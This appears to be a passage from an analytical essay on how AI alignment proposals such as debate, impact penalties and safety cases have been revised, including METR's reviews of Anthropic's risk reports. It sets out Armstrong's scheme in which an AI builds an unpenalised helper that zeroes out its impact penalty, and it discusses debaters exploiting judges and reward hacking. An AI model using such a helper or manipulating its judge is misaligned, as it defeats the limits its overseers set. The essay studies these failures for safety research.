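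A capable judge can still be biased. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model wrote speeches from two separate plans. The content plan fixed the facts, the evidence and the conclusion, and the style plan changed only how the speech connected them, so any effect of the style plan on a verdict would come from presentation. The paper concludes that cognitive biases compromise debate, and it gives researchers a way to measure one of the worries from 2018.

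*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a different objection, that honest debaters can reveal information in the transcript that they should have withheld. This doesn't refute the original claim, which was only about truth, but a developer who wants safe debates would still have to deal with the problem.

### Charging an AI for side effects

Debate is an attempt to give an AI better rewards. Designers of impact penalties assume that the reward will leave something out and try to limit the damage. For example, a robot that hasn't been told vases matter may break one while crossing a room. A rule against breaking vases would protect only vases, so the designers look for a general way to penalize the robot for disturbing things.

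Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, set out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). It charges an AI for making situations harder to reach. Let R(x, s) measure how easily the AI can get from situation x to situation s, from 0 for impossible to 1 for immediate. If c is the current situation, b is the baseline for comparison and N is the number of possible situations, then

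penalty = (1/N) × Σₛ max(R(b, s) − R(c, s), 0).

In a toy world with ten possible situations, four include an unbroken vase. If the AI breaks the vase, it can no longer reach those four. If it can still reach the other six as easily as before, the penalty is 4/10. The penalty for moving a chair is almost zero, because the AI can move it back.

The baseline is the difficult choice, because each obvious candidate fixes a fault in the previous one but has a fault of its own.

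| Baseline | Bad incentive |
|---|---|
| the situation at the start | the AI may stop other people from changing anything |
| the situation if the AI had never acted | the AI may undo its own good work |
| the situation if the AI did nothing at this step | the AI pays nothing for harm that doing nothing would also cause |

The second fault appears when an AI earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. Without the AI, the vase would have broken, so once the AI has its reward, it can bring the world closer to the baseline by putting the vase back on the belt. Comparing one step at a time removes this incentive, because the vase stays safe if the AI now does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues took this third baseline from Alexander Turner's work and added "stepwise" to the title of their paper.

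The third fault matters when doing nothing is dangerous. In a moving car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so the penalty doesn't discourage the AI from crashing. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the baseline for a car could be following the road, but say that such a baseline is hard to define without referring to the task. A designer would have to work out a sensible baseline for every task, and avoiding that work was one attraction of a general penalty.

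### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Relative reachability also requires a list of possible situations and a measure of how far apart they are. Krakovna and colleagues computed reachability between every pair of situations, which is practical only in very small worlds. They also noted that people care much more about some situations than others.

Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli avoided the list in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). They gave the AI a few extra goals and charged it for changing how well it could pursue them. Let R(s, a) be the ordinary reward for action a in situation s, and Qᵢ(s, a) the best result the AI could then achieve on extra goal i. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the AI receives

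R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where λ sets how cautious it is.

Suppose a robot has two extra goals, arranging flowers in the vase and reaching the window. If it does nothing, it could score 10 on each, so the denominator is 20. Walking through the vase lowers its flower score to 2 and raises its window score to 11, because it is now closer to the window. The changes of 8 and 1 add up to 9, so the fraction is 9/20. Going round the vase changes only the window score, from 10 to 9, so the fraction is 1/20.

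| Action | Ordinary reward | Total if λ = 1 | Total if λ = 10 | Total if λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk through the vase | 5 | 4.55 | 0.5 | −40 |
| go round it | 4 | 3.95 | 3.5 | −1 |
| do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot breaks the vase if λ is below 2.5, goes round it if λ is between 2.5 and 80, and stays where it is if λ is above 80. Turner proposed choosing λ by starting with a very large value and lowering it until the AI does something useful. This is much safer than guessing, but somebody still has to recognise a good plan when it appears.

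The penalty counts gains as well as losses, as the extra point for the window shows. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on this method, explains that counting both helps avoid giving the AI a reason to manipulate or protect particular abilities. Counting gains also penalizes an AI for becoming more powerful, which relative reachability does not do.

In small simulated worlds, the method worked even when the researchers generated the extra goals at random. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports tests over many settings, in which the method compared well with one based on reachability. The prediction that random goals would work was surprising, because they carry no information about what people want, but it came true. Random goals work because an AI that can still pursue many different goals can often still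 pursue the right one.

Turner and his colleagues expected designers to make mistakes in the reward and correct them later. They wanted the AI to leave the world in a state where a correction would still help, but they did not claim that the AI would be safe.

### An AI that builds a helper

The penalty measures what the AI itself can achieve, so the AI might get another machine to do the damage. Stuart Armstrong developed this objection in a series of posts in 2020. Like the proposals, his objection went through revisions. Readers had trouble following the posts, so he rewrote them as one essay, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

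Suppose the robot builds a powerful helper that shares its main goal and has no penalty. The robot could then do far more than before, which should bring a large penalty. But the helper can hold the robot back until its scores on the extra goals are exactly what they would have been if it had done nothing. The penalty becomes |10 − 10| + |10 − 10| = 0. From then on the robot does nothing, which the stepwise baseline never penalizes, and the helper pursues the main goal without limits.

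The robot has to build the helper without incurring a large penalty along the way, and in *Appendix*, Armstrong describes how it might. For example, the helper could stand ready to take something apart if the robot ever asked. The robot never asks, but being able to ask counts towards what it can achieve, which gives the helper a way to adjust the penalty. Armstrong argues that a powerful enough helper would have many such methods. He finds the trick less tidy when the baseline is a world where the AI never acted, but thinks it would mostly work there too.

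Turner instead tried penalizing the AI for becoming better able to achieve its own main goal. This should penalize an AI that builds a powerful helper to pursue that goal. The new penalty replaced the random extra goals, so earlier experiments with those goals provide little evidence about it. Nobody has shown that the new penalty stops every version of Armstrong's trick.

Turner also distinguished two ways a proposal like his can fail: the idea may not capture what people want, or the formula may not capture the idea. His idea was that an AI should achieve its goal without gaining power, and on this view Armstrong had refuted a formula but not the idea. The distinction is fair, since the robot and its helper plainly have gained power, which the idea rules out. But as long as the idea can survive the failure of any particular formula, critics can't refute it with a counterexample like Armstrong's.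 Developers can't use it in that form either, because they can train an AI only on a formula.

### What the designers later concluded

In a 2021 interview on the AI research podcast AXRP, Krakovna agreed with Rohin Shah that it is probably impossible to construct a useful impact penalty that takes no account of human values. She mentioned Armstrong's example of a bucket of water, where spilling the bucket may be trivial or a disaster, depending on whether anyone cares exactly what was in it. This is a large concession, because much of the appeal of a general penalty was that designers wouldn't have to specify human values first.

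Turner's interest moved from side effects to power. When AXRP interviewed him that year, he discussed his penalty together with a second paper, on why the best strategies for most goals tend to involve seeking power. His thesis the next year had power-seeking in its title. Lakatos would probably have accepted this change of problem, even though solving the new problem wouldn't protect the vase, because preventing an AI from gaining power is arguably more important than preventing side effects.

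### How the two histories compare

Critics can ask of each revision whether it claims less, names the assumption that failed, and offers a new test.

| Revision | Claims less than before? | Names the failed assumption? | Offers a new test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate after obfuscated arguments (2020) | yes, and says so | yes, that an honest debater can find the flaw | yes, a recipe for arguments that defeat it |
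| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | yes, it needs the reasoning in full | yes, unlimited computing power | yes, a limited honest debater against an unlimited liar |
| Prover–estimator debate (2025–26) | yes, it excludes fragile arguments | yes, that somebody must locate the flaw | yes, the prover's reward shows whether training worked |
| Stepwise baseline | no | partly | yes, cases where doing nothing is harmful |
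| Attainable utility preservation | yes, it aims to keep correction possible | yes, that designers need a list of situations | yes, random extra goals |
| Penalty on the AI's own goal | yes, it is mainly about power | partly, that random goals reveal gains in power | yes, whether building a helper costs the AI |

Debate has been stated more exactly than impact penalties. Its central claim in 2018 was a sentence about lying, and by 2026 its designers had a theorem with stated conditions, exact enough for somebody to find an error in it. The prover's reward is a useful test because developers can measure it without knowing the right answers. If it stays below a known level, the theory implies that training hasn't worked.

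But the exact version covers less than the original hope did, and people disagree about how much it achieves. One researcher admired the mathematics but didn't think the result should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that divide questions into parts. Another replied that it should change many minds, because most people hadn't realised that obfuscation threatens only the honest prover's ability to win. The first researcher also called the paper's title misleading and expected a new one in the next version. The 2026 revision kept the title, although its abstract says only that the method mitigates the problem.

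The disagreement depends on how many important arguments are stable. Barnes and Christiano said in 2020 that a judge could trust an argument robust enough to survive a few mistakes, but they doubted that many important decisions have one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues made this condition precise and designed prover–estimator debate around it, but they list when real debates meet it as an open problem. If few do, prover–estimator debate will be safe but seldom useful. Researchers could begin to find out by estimating ρ for a sample of real expert arguments.

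The history of impact penalties better supports the complaint that repairs move a flaw instead of removing it. Each new baseline removed one bad incentive and left another, and a penalty on the AI's own abilities gave it a reason to act through a helper. Krakovna's conclusion suggests a common cause: no formula can tell harmless changes from harmful ones without information about what people value. Turner was more optimistic. When a critic argued that a robust penalty for complicated worlds would need specific knowledge of them, he answered that simple penalties had already worked in complicated simulations. Those simulations contained no AI capable of building a helper, so they couldn't test Armstrong's objection.

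## What counting each revision as a new proposal would mean for alignment

When a scheme changes, cryptographers count earlier analysis only where it still applies. Alignment researchers could do the same if designers kept a record of each version of a proposal. No standards body would require this record, so it has to be simple enough that designers will keep it voluntarily.

### A record for each version

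A designer who publishes or changes a proposal would write down six things:

1. the specification and its date
2. the claim, including which result would count as a break
3. the assumptions behind the claim
4. a version number
5. every change since the previous version
6. for each earlier criticism and each earlier result in the proposal's favour, whether it still applies and why

The last item takes the most work. An old result carries over if the revision didn't change anything the result relied on. Otherwise somebody has to redo the argument or experiment, or drop the result. When nobody can tell whether a result carries over, it is safer to assume that criticisms still apply and supporting results don't. A developer who wrongly drops a criticism could end up trusting an unsafe system, while wrongly dropping a supporting result usually only means spending time repeating an experiment.

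The designer shouldn't have the final word on what carries over from one version to the next, because he benefits from keeping the favourable results. In NIST's contests, the designers listed their changes and NIST judged them. An alignment researcher can at least give a reason for each decision, so that a critic can dispute one without rereading everything.

In the example of the AI purchasing agent, version 1 limited the agent to $1,000 per transaction, version 2 limited it to $1,000 a day, and version 3 also banned contracts. The critic raised the problem of contracts in response to version 2, but it applied to version 1 as well. Anyone still using version 1 would learn from a record that it had two known faults.

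### Two changes to debate

Suppose a developer trains AI systems with the 2018 form of debate and is considering two changes. The first would let a debater question a saved copy of its opponent, a rule OpenAI's researchers introduced to catch ambiguous claims. The second, invented for this example, would change the judge, a model that learned to imitate ordinary people's verdicts. The developer would train it on debates about questions with known answers.

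| Earlier result | After adding the saved copy | After retraining the judge |
|---|---|---|
| an ideal debate can settle any question in PSPACE | needs a new proof, which Barnes and Christiano report for the larger class NEXP | still holds if the new judge fits the proof's assumptions |
| the honest side usually won the game with handwritten digits | still true, but no evidence for the new rule, since pixels aren't ambiguous | still true, but no evidence about the new judge |
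| a debater can exploit ambiguous words | partly answered | still applies |
| a debater can build a long argument whose flaw neither side can find | still applies, because the saved copy can't find the flaw either | still applies, because neither debater can show the judge the flaw |
| presentation can sway a verdict | still applies | still applies until somebody tests the new judge |
| training with debate reduced reward hacking | somebody must repeat the experiment | somebody must repeat the experiment |

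The new rule requires a new proof because it gives both debaters more options. Even if an honest debater ignores the saved copy, a dishonest one might use it in a way the old proof doesn't cover.

Retraining the judge can change which strategies win, though a designer might not consider it a revision because it leaves the rules of the game unchanged. Debaters learn whatever wins with the current judge, so a strategy that was nearly the best with the old judge may do poorly with the new one. The results of the training experiments therefore no longer apply after either change.

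The safety argument of Buhl and colleagues can go through the same process. Its first step, that training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, needs new evidence after either change. The second step, that few errors occur near the equilibrium, needs a new proof after the rule change and a new check of the judge's reliability after the retraining. In the third step, the reasoning about continued training still holds, but the developer would have to repeat any measurements of error rates. Neither change affects the fourth step, because it concerns only how much harm an agent with a given error rate could do in its datacentre, however the developer trained it.

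### What the rule would gain

A record of versions would help critics avoid wasted work. Yudkowsky argued at length against Christiano's million predictors, an option Christiano had already lost hope in. If Christiano had listed it under a numbered version and marked that version as abandoned, Yudkowsky could have skipped it, or his objection could have counted as a finished result about that version.

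A record would also keep people from counting support for an old version as support for a new one. The paper on prover–estimator debate kept its title when its authors corrected the main theorem in July 2026. A developer who cites the paper without a date leaves readers unsure which theorem he means, and one who relied on the 2025 version has to recheck his argument.

Unannounced changes would also be easier to see. The designer who read "important" narrowly for one critic and broadly for another would have to publish one reading, or publish two versions and admit that neither meets both objections.

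METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, already works somewhat like this. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none thought it met this threshold. But five had at first given answers that implied more risk. Anthropic followed up with all five, but one never directly answered the question.

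METR reviewed the report twice, once as it stood and once as METR expected it to read after Anthropic corrected this mistake. An appendix to the second review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), lists the two of METR's nine criticisms that the correction removed. One of the remaining seven was that the lowest answer an employee could choose was a chance below 50%, so all 16 could have chosen it while privately thinking the chance was 49%. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the original review, so the mistake stayed on the record after the correction. METR (2026) had also published separate reviews of two dated versions of an earlier report on sabotage.

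METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. A record therefore needs separate verdicts on a claim and on the argument for it, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

### What the rule would cost

METR began its official review on March 6 and published it on May 8. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covered. If every retrained model counted as a new proposal, reviewers might never catch up with the current one.

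Developers can reduce this problem by stating in advance which changes would matter. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an early attempt, in which Anthropic claimed that its assessment of two models also applied to future models within a stated scope. Anthropic's later report on Opus 4.6 listed the claims that had to stay true for the assessment to cover another model. METR mostly accepted this list in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), but wanted to add the claim that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale with weaker safeguards.

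Somebody still has to check whether a new model falls within the scope. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because it was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5. METR thought the changes in scale and training might be too large for the older model's good behaviour to give strong assurance about the newer one. It based this view partly on information Anthropic had shared privately, so an outsider with only the public text couldn't have made the same judgement.

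A more basic difficulty is that alignment researchers, unlike cryptographers, have no agreed test for whether a proposal has been broken. METR complained that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would be incompatible with its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. Without such a standard, a critic who finds the model cheating in one task out of a hundred can't say whether he has refuted the claim, even if it has a date and a version number.

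Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks people are too eager to verify and audit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' safety claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" to check. She would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses about how a company might lose control of its AI, look for evidence in many ways, and publish as much of it as they can. This is a good reason not to spend all our effort checking companies' claims one by one. But evidence also goes out of date, so investigators still have to record which model and safeguards it came from.

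The rule could also discourage people from revising early ideas. In the builder–breaker game, a builder may go through several strategies in an afternoon, and he would play much more slowly if he had to write six items for each. He might also defend his first version for longer than it deserved, to keep the support it had collected.

Worst of all, counting each revision as a new proposal could reward vagueness. A designer whose rule covers "important actions" can answer many objections without changing the wording, so his proposal stays at version 1. The purchasing agent's designer reaches version 3 because his rules are exact enough for critics to show where they fail. If readers treat a high version number as a sign of trouble, they will prefer the worse of the two proposals. Counting revisions this way works only if a proposal without a specification earns no credit for surviving criticism.

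### Applying the rule where somebody relies on a proposal

Most of these burdens fall on people who are still exploring. One compromise is to require the full record only from developers who rely on a proposal to deploy a system or to tell the public that a system is safe. Silver and Sutton could publish a speculative essay without keeping a record, but a company that deployed an AI trained with their reward function would have to say exactly which function it used.

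Counting each revision as a new proposal removes much of the reward for vagueness, because a developer can't name the version he relies on if none is exact enough to identify. It also makes the lack of a general test for whether a proposal has been broken less of a problem. Nobody can say in general how many errors an aligned system may make, but a developer with a particular use in mind can say how many his own argument allows, and critics can hold him to that figure.

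The compromise doesn't reduce the work of checking retrained models. It is also hard to say when reliance begins. A company might tell investors that its safety work "draws on" debate but never cite debate in a formal argument. And a developer who starts a record on the day of deployment may no longer know which objections led to which changes, or may not want to say.

It would help if researchers who publish early sketches dated each public version and added a few lines about what had changed. This takes minutes, and the developer can later use the notes to build a full record. Working out which results carry over from one version to the next is laborious, but it can wait until somebody wants to use the proposal.

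### Formats that fix a target

Alignment researchers already have several formats that do part of this job. In 2021 Evan Hubinger suggested that anyone proposing a way to train a safe AI should tell a two-part "training story". The first part describes what kind of model the designer hopes to get, including how it works inside and not just how it behaves. The second explains why training would produce that model and not a different one.

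In the example of the vault with the diamond, the hoped-for model is a reporter that translates what the AI knows. The second part of the story would have to explain why training wouldn't produce the human simulator instead. A critic can then argue either that the hoped-for model would still be dangerous or that training would produce something else. A training story covers the first three items of the record fairly well, but not the last three.

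*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides the arguments a developer can make for a system's safety into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would stop it, it wouldn't cause one even if it could, or trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. The kind of argument affects how long a safety case holds. Anthropic's argument in February 2026 was of the first kind, so a more capable model could invalidate it even if nobody had made a mistake.

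The debate-based sketch from the UK AI Security Institute breaks its main claim into smaller claims and sets them out in a diagram. If the smaller claims don't logically imply the larger one, the writer must add a claim explaining why they are enough. The sketch also records defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. A finished case should explain what the developer has done about each.

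Recording defeaters makes it much easier to carry criticism over from one version to the next, because each defeater belongs to a particular step. The debater who switches definitions, for example, threatens the step about error rates near an equilibrium. That defeater still applies to any later version that keeps the step, and designers who replace the step have to say whether the trick still works. Writing everything down early need not hold a proposal back. Buhl and colleagues found that it clarified their thinking, and their sketch became the basis for the alignment part of the institute's research agenda.

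AI researchers borrowed the safety case from industries where accidents can kill people. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), engineers in those industries use the case throughout a system's life to decide how to reduce its dangers, but AI researchers left out this important part and tend to use the case to justify a system after its developers have built it. A case kept for a system's whole life has to be revised, because engineers must check which claims still hold after each change to the system. A case written at the end doesn't record the designs that failed.

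A public register could hold these records. The website AI-Plans collects alignment plans and criticisms of them, so objections don't get lost in the comments under old essays. If a proposal keeps changing, each criticism would need to stay attached to the version the critic read. Otherwise, after a designer fixes a fault, a correct criticism of it could look like a misreading. A register also doesn't create more experts, so a plan with no criticisms may be one that nobody has examined.

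### A risk claim with a date

Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, gave critics a long, fixed argument to challenge. *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims, some with numbered parts, and lists the ways the argument could be wrong. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low" since February. Its rating for the risk of known chemical and biological weapons had also gone up, after Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests. Because the February ratings were dated, readers could tell that Anthropic had made the earlier weapons rating without knowing about the gap.

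In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was indeed low. But they believed this mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

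METR could be this precise because the report had stated its conclusion and its reasons separately. METR's agreement applies only to the models of July 2026, and its main reason for agreeing weakens as models become more capable. Someone who remembered only that METR had agreed with Anthropic would wrongly extend that support to later models.

METR's reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could learn of this opinion but could not examine the examples themselves. The reviewers worked only from the report and could not investigate whether it was accurate. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, and did neither.

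Redactions mattered more in November, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July, but METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

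That is a serious reason, particularly for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. But the public still gets a verdict with little of the evidence for it. The public missed much less in the spring, when Anthropic cut only five passages from its report on sabotage. METR thought that restoring them would not have improved the public's understanding much. In November METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

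The public and private texts also differed in tone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public risk report described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but readers would have imagined one further below 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. When a claim has a public and a private version, a reviewer has to say which one they are judging.

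Comparing the August report with the February one also takes some care, because Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research between the two. The threshold comes from a policy that has itself gone through many versions.

### A policy with a version history

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for limiting catastrophic risks from its AI. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, from September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the protections each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if its AI reached a level before the company could put the protections in place. Other companies later adopted similar policies, and GovAI credits such frameworks with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

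Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026 and dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop alone. Anthropic keeps the old versions on its website with their dates, and for several of them it also provides a redline, a copy with every change marked. Versions 3.1 to 3.3 have redlines, but version 3.0, which changed the most, does not. The changelog lists nine versions in less than three years, four of them in the months after version 3.0.

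Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using it. It said it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has sections on regular risk reports and external review.

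Critics saw the change as a broken promise. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included it in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic that October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces the list and the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also argued more generally that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it stays at the frontier. A company that stops while its rivals continue would lose that position.

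Mowshowitz had responded to version 3.0 in February with two articles. The first covered the change and its consequences, including the broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The second, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, evaluated the policy on its merits as a new document. He found that its basic design principle was flexibility, so he paid less attention than usual to its exact wording.

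He was right to separate the two questions, because a policy is partly an argument about how to manage risk and partly a promise. If somebody corrects an argument, people can forget the old one and judge the new one. But a promise is valuable because other people can count on it even when it becomes hard to keep. Somebody who took a job at Anthropic in 2024 because the company had promised to pause has a complaint that no improvement in the new policy can resolve. That complaint doesn't show, though, that the new policy is worse at preventing a catastrophe, or that pausing alone would have helped.

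Calvin and Amodei disagree about whether a company should bind itself in advance, not about what changed, so comparing the versions can't settle their dispute. In Version 3.0, Anthropic promises less about what it will do than in earlier versions, but it must publish more about what it knows. Every rating in its risk reports so far has been "low" or better, so nobody has seen how the company would act under the new policy if it concluded that a risk was high.
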